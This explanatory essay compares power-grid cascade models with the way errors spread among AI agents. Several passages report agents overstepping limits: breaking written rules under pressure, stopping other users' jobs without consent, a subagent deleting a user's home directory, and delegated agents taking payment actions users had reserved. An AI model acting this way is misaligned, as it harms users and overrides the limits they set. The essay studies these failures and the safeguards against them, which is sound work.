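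Even a perfectly realistic scenario would not show how often agents fail in use, because that also depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose an agent meets an unresolvable conflict between its task and a written rule once in every 2,000 tasks, and breaks the rule 43.6% of the time. It would then break a rule for this reason about twice in 10,000 tasks. If the conflict arose once in 20 tasks, the figure would be more than 200. These experiments estimate only how often an agent breaks the rule once the conflict has arisen. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot estimate incident rates in deployment.

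Grid engineers treat hidden failures the same way. They estimate how often faults occur separately from the chance that a relay responds wrongly, so they can still use an artificial test to estimate that chance. But a relay's response depends on a few electrical quantities that a tester can reproduce, while an agent's may depend on any detail of the scenario. A change of name raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, a much larger increase than over the 12 pressure messages.

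### What a loading curve for agents would need to show

Some models of grid cascades assume that a line becomes more likely to trip wrongly as its load rises. Researchers could model pressure on AI agents the same way if they could plot how often agents act unsafely as pressure rises, but the existing results aren't enough to do that.

The pressure scale would have to use something measurable in a real deployment. A grid operator can read a line's load as a percentage of its rating, but PropensityBench's levels combine five kinds of detail with the rank of the sender, and no deployment has a way to measure that combination. The number of consecutive tool errors or the time left before a deadline would be easier to use.

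Each point on the curve would have to give the chance of an unsafe action at that level of pressure, measured in fresh runs of equal length. The curve would have to start where the safe tool works and keep roughly the same shape when researchers changed the task or its wording. Researchers would have to measure it again whenever the model changed. The curve would also have to predict behavior outside the laboratory. For instance, if it showed that unsafe actions double after five tool errors in a row, deployment records should show a similar increase.

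Even such a curve would describe only one agent. Load matters in a cascade because each line that trips adds to the load on the others. For pressure to work the same way, one agent's unsafe action would have to increase the pressure on other agents, perhaps by breaking a tool they share. None of these experiments measured that, because each tested one agent at a time.

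## Modelling a cascade in a power grid

*Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) describes a computer model of how a cascade spreads through a grid. In the model, a line can trip because it is overloaded or because an earlier trip has exposed a defect in its relay.

### How the model calculates flows

The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, but the peaks do not arrive everywhere at the same instant. Engineers call the lead or lag at each place its voltage angle, and power flows mainly from places that lead to places that lag. The model uses a standard simplification called DC power flow, because its equations have the same form as those of a direct-current circuit. It ignores losses, assumes normal voltage everywhere and treats the differences in angle as small. The flows are then:

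F = b A Θ

- Θ (theta) is the list of voltage angles, one for each bus, which is a junction such as a substation.
- A records which buses each line joins. Each line has a row with 1 for the bus at one end, −1 for the bus at the other end and 0 for the rest.
- b contains 1/x for each line, where x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance.
- F is the list of flows, one for each line.

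For a single line between buses i and j, the power flow reduces to (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x. The program finds the angles by solving P = BΘ, where P is the net power each bus supplies and B = AᵀbA.

Suppose three identical lines connect a power station, a substation and a town in a triangle, and the town uses 300 MW. The direct line carries 200 MW and the route through the substation carries 100 MW, because that route has twice the reactance. If the direct line trips, all 300 MW has to go through the substation, which triples the flow on the other two lines. If each line has a limit of 250 MW, both are now at 120% of their limit, so the model trips one of them and the town loses its supply.

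### The steps of a simulated cascade

1. Choose a line at random and trip it.
2. Recalculate the flows.
3. If a line is over its limit, trip it and return to step 2.
4. If no line is over its limit, find the lines that share an end with the last one to trip. These lines are exposed, and one of them may trip wrongly.
5. If the grid has split into separate islands, continue the simulation in each one.
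6. If necessary, adjust the generators and cut off some demand. The program looks for the smallest cut that keeps every line and generator within its limits.
7. If another line is due to trip, return to step 2. Otherwise, record the demand lost.

A cascade model can reasonably start with the loss of a single line. In *Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages*, Vaiman, Bell and colleagues cite a review of 26 major events, 19 of which began with the loss of one piece of transmission equipment.

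Step 4 contains the hidden failures. If the flow on an exposed line is r times its limit, the chance of a wrong trip is:

- p, when r is 1 or less
- p + (1 − p)(r − 1)/0.4, when r is between 1 and 1.4
- 1, when r is 1.4 or more

With p at 0.01, an exposed line has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly at or below its limit and a 50.5% chance at 120% of its limit. It is unclear how often the model uses the rising part of the curve, because step 3 already trips lines that are over their limits. The curve may mainly determine which of several overloaded lines trips next.

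In the model, a relay that responds correctly to its first exposure can't trip wrongly later in the same cascade. Earlier versions gave it the same chance of tripping wrongly at every exposure. The change suits a lasting defect such as a stuck timer, which would probably take effect at the first exposure. It also makes the simulated cascade spread outward to newly exposed lines, as cascades did in the industry's records.

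Because large cascades are rare, the program uses importance sampling, which simulates wrong trips more often than they really happen and then corrects the results for the difference.

### Critical loading and heavy tails

Chen and colleagues measured loading as the average ratio of a line's flow to its limit. On the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test case, the expected loss of power began to rise sharply at a loading of about 0.79. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) calls such a point the critical loading.

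Near the critical loading, the distribution of blackout sizes also changed. Many common distributions have an exponential tail, in which doubling the size squares the probability of exceeding it. If one blackout in 100 exceeds 1,000 MW, one in 10,000 exceeds 2,000 MW and one in 100 million exceeds 4,000 MW. A power law has a heavier tail. If doubling the size only halves the probability, one in 200 exceeds 2,000 MW and one in 400 exceeds 4,000 MW.

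At a loading of 0.79, the sizes of the simulated blackouts showed some signs of following a power law, but only over a short range, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small network. At 0.65 and 0.93, the tail looked more exponential. The expected loss is higher at 0.93 than at 0.79, so the more exponential tail does not make 0.93 a safe loading.

Real blackouts have heavy tails too. Baldick and colleagues report approximate power laws in blackout records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. According to *Quantitative comparison of power grid reinforcements* (2025), large-grid simulations that use the full alternating-current equations also produce approximate power laws, so these are not just a product of the DC simplification.

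Chen and colleagues infer that the North American grid may have been running near its critical loading. One proposed explanation is that growing demand raises the loading until blackouts lead engineers to add capacity, which lowers it again. Physicists call such a process self-organized criticality. If this explanation is right, running the grid at a lower loading could make the largest blackouts far rarer.

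### Reserves, faster control and better relays

Chen and colleagues tested other remedies on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid, including spinning reserve, which is spare capacity in generators that are already running. With reserves of 1% of demand, the tail was heavy, but with more than about 20% it was close to exponential. The benefit does not last if demand keeps growing and nobody builds new lines, because the spare power can't get through lines that are already full.

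Faster control also reduced the expected loss. The program normally adjusted generation and demand after every third trip and whenever the grid split. Adjusting them after every trip instead of every fourth reduced the expected loss by almost 60%.

Better relays, represented by a lower p, made the tail steeper, so large blackouts became rarer. But the tail remained heavy even when p fell from 0.02 to 0.005 on every line at once, which Chen and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what better protection could achieve. This is probably because overloads can continue a cascade without any defective relays.

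Improving every relay equally is also inefficient, because some matter far more than others. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk*, used a similar curve on a 300-bus network with 411 lines and transformers. They lowered the basic failure probability of one component at a time by 0.001 and measured the change in expected loss:

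| Component | All blackouts | Blackouts of 1,500 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| No. 204 | −6.0% | −11.0% |
| No. 259 | −0.6% | −16.7% |
| Average of all 411 | −0.2% | −0.5% |

Component 259 has little effect on ordinary blackouts but the largest effect on serious ones. An engineer who ranked components by their contribution to total losses would give it low priority. The component numbers apply only to this test network, but the ranking could change with blackout size on a real grid too.

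### Where the estimate of p comes from

Nobody had measured p directly, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by adjusting it until the model's tail had about the same slope as the North American blackout data. This gave a value of roughly 0.01.

They also made a rough calculation from the western region's record of about 150 events in 16 years. It assumes that a cascade could start in any cycle of the alternating current, of which there are 60 a second:

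16 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 × 60 = 3.03 × 10¹⁰ cycles

150 / (3.03 × 10¹⁰) = 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ events per cycle

The paper prints 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ rather than 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, but the difference hardly affects the estimate of p, the probability of each hidden failure. Major disturbances typically involved four or five hidden failures. If the failures are independent, five of them give p⁵ = 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, so p is about 0.022, and four give a p of about 0.008. Both results are consistent with a p of about 0.01 to 0.02.

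The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on counting cycles. Only a disturbance exposes a hidden failure, and disturbances are much rarer than cycles. If the region had 10,000 faults a year, for example, counting faults instead of cycles would give a p of about 0.25. The match with the slope of the tail is better evidence, although it depends on the rest of the model being right.

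### Counting failures with a branching process

A branching process is a much simpler model that ignores the grid and only counts failures. Each failure independently causes a random number of further failures in the next stage, and the average number is the propagation rate, λ. One initial failure causes λ failures on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is:

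1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

| λ | Average total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

A small increase in λ therefore matters much more when λ is already close to 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. Real cascades still end because the grid runs out of lines. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) adapted a standard method of estimating λ to allow for this.

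*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applies the model to 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. It groups successive outages into one cascade if they were no more than an hour apart, and starts a new stage within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. This produces 5,227 cascades, most of them short.

| Stage | Outages in all cascades | λ from the previous stage |
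|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 6,254 | |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

After stage 4, λ levelled off at about 0.75. Over all stages it was 0.29, which gives an average total of 1.42 outages for each initial one. That equals 8,864 divided by 6,254, but the match does not test the model because λ comes from the same counts. With the rising values of λ, the model also reproduced well how often cascades of each size occurred, which is a better test.

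The overall figure of 0.29 is misleading once a cascade is under way. At a λ of 0.75, each new outage results in an average of four outages, including itself. Dobson and Carreras also calculated that if engineers can reduce λ at only one stage, reducing it at an early stage best prevents long cascades.

Grouping outages by time does not prove that one caused the next. A storm can take out ten lines in an hour without any outage causing another, and the method would still count most of them as propagation. Storms may also explain part of the rise in λ, because cascades that reach the later stages are more likely to have happened in bad weather.

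*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) supports this concern. Across 10,942 outages over 14 years, a cascade again became more likely to continue the longer it had lasted. Dobson estimated from a curve fitted to the data that 0.5% of all cascades reach ten or more stages, compared with 3.7% of cascades during storms.

Qi, Sun and Mei (2014) point out in *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* that the branching process also can't identify which lines will fail, where or why. They instead estimate, for each pair of components, the chance that one's failure causes the other's. This can show which links to weaken, but it requires many more recorded or simulated cascades than estimating a single λ.

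### Another explanation for the heavy tail

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) argues that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so when a grid splits and one part runs short of power, the size of the shortage depends mostly on the largest city in that part. In US data, the tails of city sizes and blackout sizes have similar slopes. When Nesti and colleagues made the cities in their simulations more even in size, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared.

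They also object to branching models of blackout size. At the critical value λ = 1, such a model predicts an infinite average blackout size because the tail is so heavy, but statistical methods that focus on the largest blackouts indicate a finite average.

The two explanations imply different benefits from upgrading a grid. Chen and colleagues suggest that lowering the loading could turn a heavy tail into an exponential one. According to Nesti and colleagues, an upgrade lowers the probability of large blackouts by a roughly constant factor but leaves the slope of the tail unchanged. If an upgrade halved the probability of a 1,000 MW blackout, it would also roughly halve the probability of a 10,000 MW one.

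Neither explanation has decisive evidence. City sizes can't explain why the tail in the 118-bus simulations changed with loading, but that network was small and the power law covered only a short range. Nesti and colleagues found no heavy tail when they simulated the German grid with its actual cities, which they attribute to the network having fewer than 600 buses. In *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) extend the city-size argument to road traffic and other networks, and acknowledge that researchers have not reached a consensus.

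### What the DC model leaves out

DC power flow assumes normal voltage, so it could not have represented the 2025 Iberian blackout. Meyur considers the method unsuitable for any cascade that affects voltage stability.

In *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) compared the DC model with the full alternating-current equations on a 24-bus test network. They removed buses or lines in random order and calculated how much demand the rest of the grid could still supply. The DC model nearly always underestimated the loss. They did not simulate cascades, where such errors could build up from one step to the next. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) simulated cascades in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* and found that a DC model and a more detailed one tended to agree on the early stages but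 differed substantially later.

Chen and colleagues call their model oversimplified and expect its results to be right in direction but not necessarily in size. The model covers relays that trip wrongly but not those that fail to trip. It also trips one line at a time, whereas Chile's worst blackout in 15 years began in February 2025 when a protection failure shut down both circuits of the main north-south line, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

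There is little data to check these models against. North America had only about 400 major blackouts in the 16 years that Chen and colleagues studied. Baldick and colleagues call the lack of detailed, standardized data on failures of protection and control systems a major hurdle.

### Why a map of the network is not enough

Some researchers leave out the physics and model only which buses have lines between them. In many of these models, the load of a failed bus moves to its nearest neighbors. On a real grid, it may move to a distant route instead, and a neighbor can carry less than before.

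Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested the shape-only approach on 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They removed up to ten buses at a time and calculated the average share of generators that each point could no longer reach through working lines. The correlation between this share and the blackout size in a DC cascade model was 0.48 overall and ranged from 0.14 to 0.62, depending on how they chose the buses. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts.

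The choice of model can also change which parts of a grid seem to need the most protection. An earlier shape-based study concluded that attacks on lightly loaded buses could do disproportionate damage. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, losing the ten buses that carried the least power caused an average blackout of 5%, compared with 20% for ten random buses and 72% for the ten that carried the most.

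Shape-only models are much more reliable for averages than for predicting what a particular failure will do. Hines and colleagues found similar overall trends with both approaches, and *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) cites evidence that the two behave alike statistically under deliberate attack. LaRocca and colleagues found that shape-only measures had the largest errors, but adding just the generators' capacity and the demand at each bus made predictions much better, especially when buses failed.

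A diagram of which AI agents exchange messages has the same weakness. In the invoice company, if the agent that pays bills stops working, its bills might wait in a queue, go to a second payment agent or go to an employee. The diagram would look the same in all three cases, but only the second would add to another agent's load. By analogy with the grid results, a useful model would need to include at least how much work each agent receives, how much it can handle and where its work goes if it fails.

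## How errors spread from agent to agent

A diagram of which agents exchange messages leaves out some of the ways they can affect each other, such as a shared file or an overloaded tool. Failures could spread among the invoice company's three agents by at least five routes:

| Route | What carries the failure | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An output accepted as input | A misread amount that the next agent uses | Checking the amount against the original invoice |
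| Shared memory | A wrong bank account saved in a supplier's notes | Recording the source of each note and letting old notes expire |
| A shared tool or service | A spending budget that one agent uses up | A limit for each agent, or one agent that sets priorities |
| Delegated authority | A task passed on without the rule that limited it | Checking each action against the original request |
| Repeated retries | Extra requests that overload the payment tool | A cap on retries |

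In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) also compare AI agents with power grids. They propose mapping where one part of a system depends on another and placing checkpoints there, but they do not test this. Researchers have measured some of the routes by which errors spread far better than others.

### How often the next agent corrects a mistake

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic could change the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations.

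The published repair rates look very low. Depending on the model, executors corrected 1.27% to 10.01% of answers and critics 2.66% to 5.20%. But these appear to be percentages of all answers, including those that were already right. The rates match whole numbers of questions from AGIEval, one of the three test sets, and combining them with the paper's other figures gives totals that balance exactly:

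| Stage | Wrong answers received | Corrected | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

By this reconstruction, each stage corrected about 27% of the wrong answers it received. Agents changed a right answer to a wrong one about 1% of the time or less.

The 73% may include errors the next agent would have made anyway, because some questions were hard. To separate these from errors that spread, a researcher would have to give the same agent a correct proposal for the same question and compare the results. The models are also old, and few real tasks come with five answers to choose from.

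The form of the handoff sometimes mattered a lot. When Claude filled all three roles, a structured handoff raised accuracy on programming questions from 61.4% to 97.6% but made almost no difference on logic questions.

### When checking is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents take as much care over safety as a single agent does. In one task, a manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

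The teams' programs missed more patients than programs written by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. How a model performs alone, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

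Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. They had a language model read the records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the average gap, leaving 4 of the 24 points unexplained.

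This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification and a coding agent served as safety lead, with the authority to fix any part of the program. All the agents were Claude models, so other models might respond differently.

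The invoice company has a similar gap, because no agent has the job of comparing the first agent's record with the invoice.

### Shared memory and shared resources

A wrong note in shared memory can reach other agents, possibly weeks later, even if they never exchange messages with the agent that wrote it. Pan and colleagues recommend screening notes before storing them, letting them expire and rejecting those that contradict better evidence. They do not measure how well these controls work.

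Shared notes can also help agents coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a clinic where each patient had a separate agent and all the agents could read and write patient notes. For four of the five models, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as agents that could.

The study mainly compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible result even when they could exchange messages, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

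Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models interfered with one another, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

In another setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, a user's special request reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in its context before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honored the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference here, although a lead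 helped considerably with the computing budget.

These experiments show that agents sharing a resource can do worse as a group. They do not show how many further failures each failure caused, so they can't provide a value for λ, the propagation rate.

### Retries that add to the load

Retrying a failed request is sensible for one agent but can be harmful when many do it at once. In a hypothetical example, a payment tool can handle 100 requests a minute and agents normally send 70. A fault then makes 40% of requests fail.

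- If agents retry until they succeed, the load rises to 70 / (1 − 0.4) = 117 requests a minute. This is more than the tool can handle, so more requests fail and lead to more retries.
- If agents retry only once, the load is 70 × 1.4 = 98 requests a minute, just within the tool's capacity.

During the AWS outage, many servers tried to reconnect at once and caused a similar overload. Pan and colleagues list circuit breakers among the controls for failing tools. In software, a circuit breaker is a program that temporarily stops sending requests to a failing service. The pause gives the service time to recover but also blocks requests that would have succeeded.

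### Limits that get lost in delegation

When one agent delegates a task to another, it may pass on the goal without the limits. In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and reports a controlled test of the problem.

They used 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some preparation but reserved certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. The agents had the tools to do both. These are the averages for five models:

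| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| Several agents with no supervisor | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 19.8% |

Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase. More than 70% of the losses of users' limits happened at the first handoff, rather than gradually over successive handoffs. Deeper hierarchies mainly gave agents more opportunities to act without a limit that had already been lost.

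Such a loss can stay hidden. In teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the user's limit was missing or weakened in about 45% of tasks. But under supervisors these teams took an unauthorized action in only 1.0% of tasks, because the workers usually held back anyway. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the rate rose to 24.9%. That was also higher than the 9.4% average for all-Nano teams.

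This closely resembles a hidden relay failure. The limit was already missing, and the change of workers exposed the defect. A company that switched to cheaper workers could expose the same kind of defect, even if its records had shown almost no violations until then.

Xu and colleagues also compared two safeguards. One checked each action against rules derived from the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions in every model configuration and lowered the task completion rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The other passed the rules from agent to agent with the task, and each agent could tighten but not loosen them. It prevented every unauthorized action but blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required. In relay terms, it had high dependability but poor security.

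### Models that make the same mistake

A second agent is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time. The models matched considerably more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models. Upgrading two agents to more accurate models could therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

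In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one handed work to the other. When both used the same small model, both failed in 90.0% of the cases where at least one did. This figure may combine errors that spread from the first agent to the second with errors that both would have made separately. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it further.

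Identical agents can also make identical decisions when none of them has made an error. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents using the same model saw a shared record of past successes. In all 24 trials, every agent in the group chose the same option.

### A worked example of λ

The branching formula used for line outages can show how sensitive an agent deployment might be to small changes. The numbers in this example are invented.

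Suppose four agents read each wrong output, and each accepts it with probability 0.20. One wrong output then directly causes λ = 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 further errors on average. The expected total, including the first error, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If agents working in haste accept wrong outputs with probability 0.24, λ rises to 0.96 and the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.96) = 25. An increase of four percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed in daily work, makes the expected total five times as large.

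Correcting errors has a similarly large effect when λ is close to 1. If a check catches a quarter of the accepted errors before any other agent reads them, λ falls from 0.96 to 0.72 and the expected total falls from 25 to 3.6.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same formula to delegation. If each agent with authority creates four helpers on average and gives each one authority with probability 0.20, the expected number of agents with authority is 5. Here the formula counts agents able to do harm, not errors.

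### Whether the formula can be used

The formula assumes that errors spread independently and that λ stays the same throughout. Agents are likely to violate both assumptions.

Suppose the four readers in the example use the same model and always make the same decision. All four then have a 20% chance of accepting a wrong output together, and otherwise none accepts it. λ is still 0.8 and the expected total is still 5, but 80% of errors now stop immediately, compared with 0.8⁴, or 41%, when the readers decide independently. The errors that spread reach an average total of 21 instead of about 8. A team could therefore see long quiet periods between much larger cascades.

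The average total does change if some errors are more convincing than others. Suppose agents accept half of all errors with probability 0.16 and the other half with probability 0.24. The average probability is still 0.20, but the expected totals are 2.8 and 25, which average 13.9. The formula with a single λ of 0.8 gives 5. Shared models make such differences more likely, because an error that convinces one agent will probably convince others like it.

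Errors can also persist. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with an equation similar to those used for epidemics:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

- s(t) describes how far the error has taken hold in each agent at step t.
- A records which agents are exposed to which others.
- β is the rate at which agents adopt the error.
- δ is the rate at which they recover from it.
- I is the identity matrix, which carries over each agent's own state.

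λ is again 0.8 if β is 0.20, each agent has four readers, and every error lasts one step (δ = 1). If δ is 0.5 instead, an error lasts two steps on average, so λ doubles to 1.6 and errors multiply. A wrong note that stays in shared memory could therefore be more dangerous than the same mistake in a message that agents read once.

The model reproduced fast spread in highly connected teams and slower spread in decentralized ones. For some teams, however, one version of the model fitted the data only with β at its maximum and δ at zero, so the fitted values may not be the agents' real rates. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain of agents in which errors can shrink as well as grow.

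The connections in A may also change, because agents can stop responding, start new helpers or, as in the Hugging Face incident, set up an unplanned message board. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies λ to agents' claims, whether true or false. In its model, claims that are already active attract more activity, so λ varies between claims. Growth eventually stops because the number of agents and the length of their tasks are limited.

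The formula is still useful as an illustration, and perhaps for comparing two versions of one deployment. To predict the size of a cascade with it, we would need evidence that λ stays reasonably stable, which these studies do not provide.

### What a deployment would have to log

Pan and colleagues list the field records needed to estimate failure rates in systems with several agents, including handoffs, the sources of information, independent checks and how the agents are connected. They note that no suitable long-term log from real use is available yet. To estimate λ, the invoice company would need at least these:

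| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every output an agent reads, including those it rejects | Acceptance rates require a count of exposures |
| The sources behind each output | These link a wrong output to an earlier one |
| Checks of a random sample against the original invoices | Otherwise the log leaves out errors that nobody noticed |
| The time of each correction | This shows how long an error could spread |
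| Model versions, workload and retries | λ may change with any of them |
| Which agents could read from which others at the time | The connections may change during a task |

If the log contains 200 wrong outputs and 80 of them repeat an error from an earlier output, a first estimate of λ is 80 / 200 = 0.4. The same method gives the overall λ of 0.29 for line outages.

Some of the 80 agents might have made the same mistake without the earlier error. The company can test this by rerunning those steps with the correct input, whereas grid engineers can't rerun a storm. The rerun has to use the same model version and, as far as possible, the same memory and tool results. If 30 of the 80 outputs are still wrong, λ falls to 50 / 200 = 0.25.

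Detailed logs create privacy risks. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that the records needed to trace a medical agent's error may contain intimate information about patients. They suggest limiting who can see each part of a log and keeping routine data for less time than evidence about incidents. But deleting routine records too soon would remove cases in which agents correctly rejected an error, making the acceptance rate look too high.

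A company's log also covers only its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that agents from different organizations can produce failures that no single organization's controls can reach. If a supplier's agent accepts a wrong figure and passes it on to other customers, the invoice company would not count the resulting errors and would underestimate λ.

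## Estimating cascades too rare to observe

If a cascade needs four relays to act wrongly, each with a probability of 0.01, it happens on average once in 10⁸ exposures, assuming the failures are independent. A program that simulates one fault after another will almost never produce it. Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, estimate the number of runs needed as 100 divided by the event's probability, for a 95% chance of being within 20% of the true value. For this cascade that means 10¹⁰ runs, enough to produce it about 100 times, which would take about 32 years at a tenth of a second each.

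### Importance sampling

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by making wrong trips more frequent in their simulations and correcting for it afterward. They estimate the probability of each path, meaning a particular sequence of trips, as:

(times the path occurred / number of runs) × (actual probability of the path / its probability in the simulation)

The second ratio is the path's weight. For the chain of four failures, the calculation could go like this:

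1. Raise each failure's probability from 0.01 to 0.5.
2. Run 10,000 trials. The chain should appear about 10,000 × 0.5⁴ = 625 times.
3. Give each appearance a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.
4. Multiply the frequency by the weight: 0.0625 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸.

An estimate based on 625 appearances will usually be within about 8% of the truth. Ordinary simulation would take about 67 billion runs to be as accurate.

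Relays that correctly stay idle also affect the weight. Suppose the first trip exposes four lines, one of which trips wrongly, and that second trip exposes four more, two of which trip wrongly. Each of the three wrong trips contributes a factor of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the five relays that correctly stay idle contributes 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weight is 0.02³ × 1.98⁵, or about 0.00024. On a path with 20 correct relays, their factors alone multiply to about 860,000. Such a path rarely occurs in the simulation, but a single occurrence can dominate the estimate.

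Bae and Thorp's variant avoids this. It lists the distinct paths that lead to a blackout and adds up their actual probabilities, counting each path once no matter how often it occurred. The total is a lower bound because it leaves out paths that never occurred in the runs. On a 179-bus model of the western US grid, with p set to 0.09 and the same line always tripping first, 1,000 runs produced 163 paths. Seven of them accounted for nearly all of the total probability of 0.0104, and the most likely path, which involved two wrong trips, made up 78% of it.

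### Which relays to improve first

In a 1999 follow-up, Bae and Thorp used simulated paths to rank the 34 lines of the New England 39-bus system, a standard test network. They counted the isolation of any bus as a blackout.

1. Trip one line and collect the paths that lead to a blackout.
2. For each line, add up the probabilities of the paths in which it trips.
3. Repeat this for every starting line and add up each line's results.

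The full score also accounts for how likely each starting line is to have a fault and the cost of losing the line being scored. Bae and Thorp set all these factors to 1 for the test.

They then halved p for one line at a time and recalculated the total probability of a blackout. The probability fell most for lines 31, 32 and 34, which also had the highest scores. Improving all three together helped more than improving any one.

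The scores agree with the reductions largely because of arithmetic. Halving a line's p roughly halves the probability of every path in which that line trips wrongly, so if those paths make up 40% of the total, the total falls by about 20%. The ranking also depends on the factors set to 1. A line through a forest may have ten times as many faults as a line across a desert, so a utility would want to weight the two lines differently.

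Bae and Thorp also argue that reducing the probability of a hidden failure never raises the risk of a blackout. This isn't obvious, because reducing that probability makes some paths more likely. If line j has a hidden-failure probability of x, any path that exposes the line without tripping it has a probability proportional to 1 − x.

They pair each such blackout path with another in which line j also trips. Losing one more line does not undo a blackout, so both paths count. If the rest of the path has probability α, the pair has a combined probability of α(1 − x) + αx = α, which does not depend on x. The remaining paths either never expose line j or include its wrong trip. Those that include the wrong trip become less likely as x falls, provided that x is small. In the New England simulations, none of the 34 reductions raised the total.

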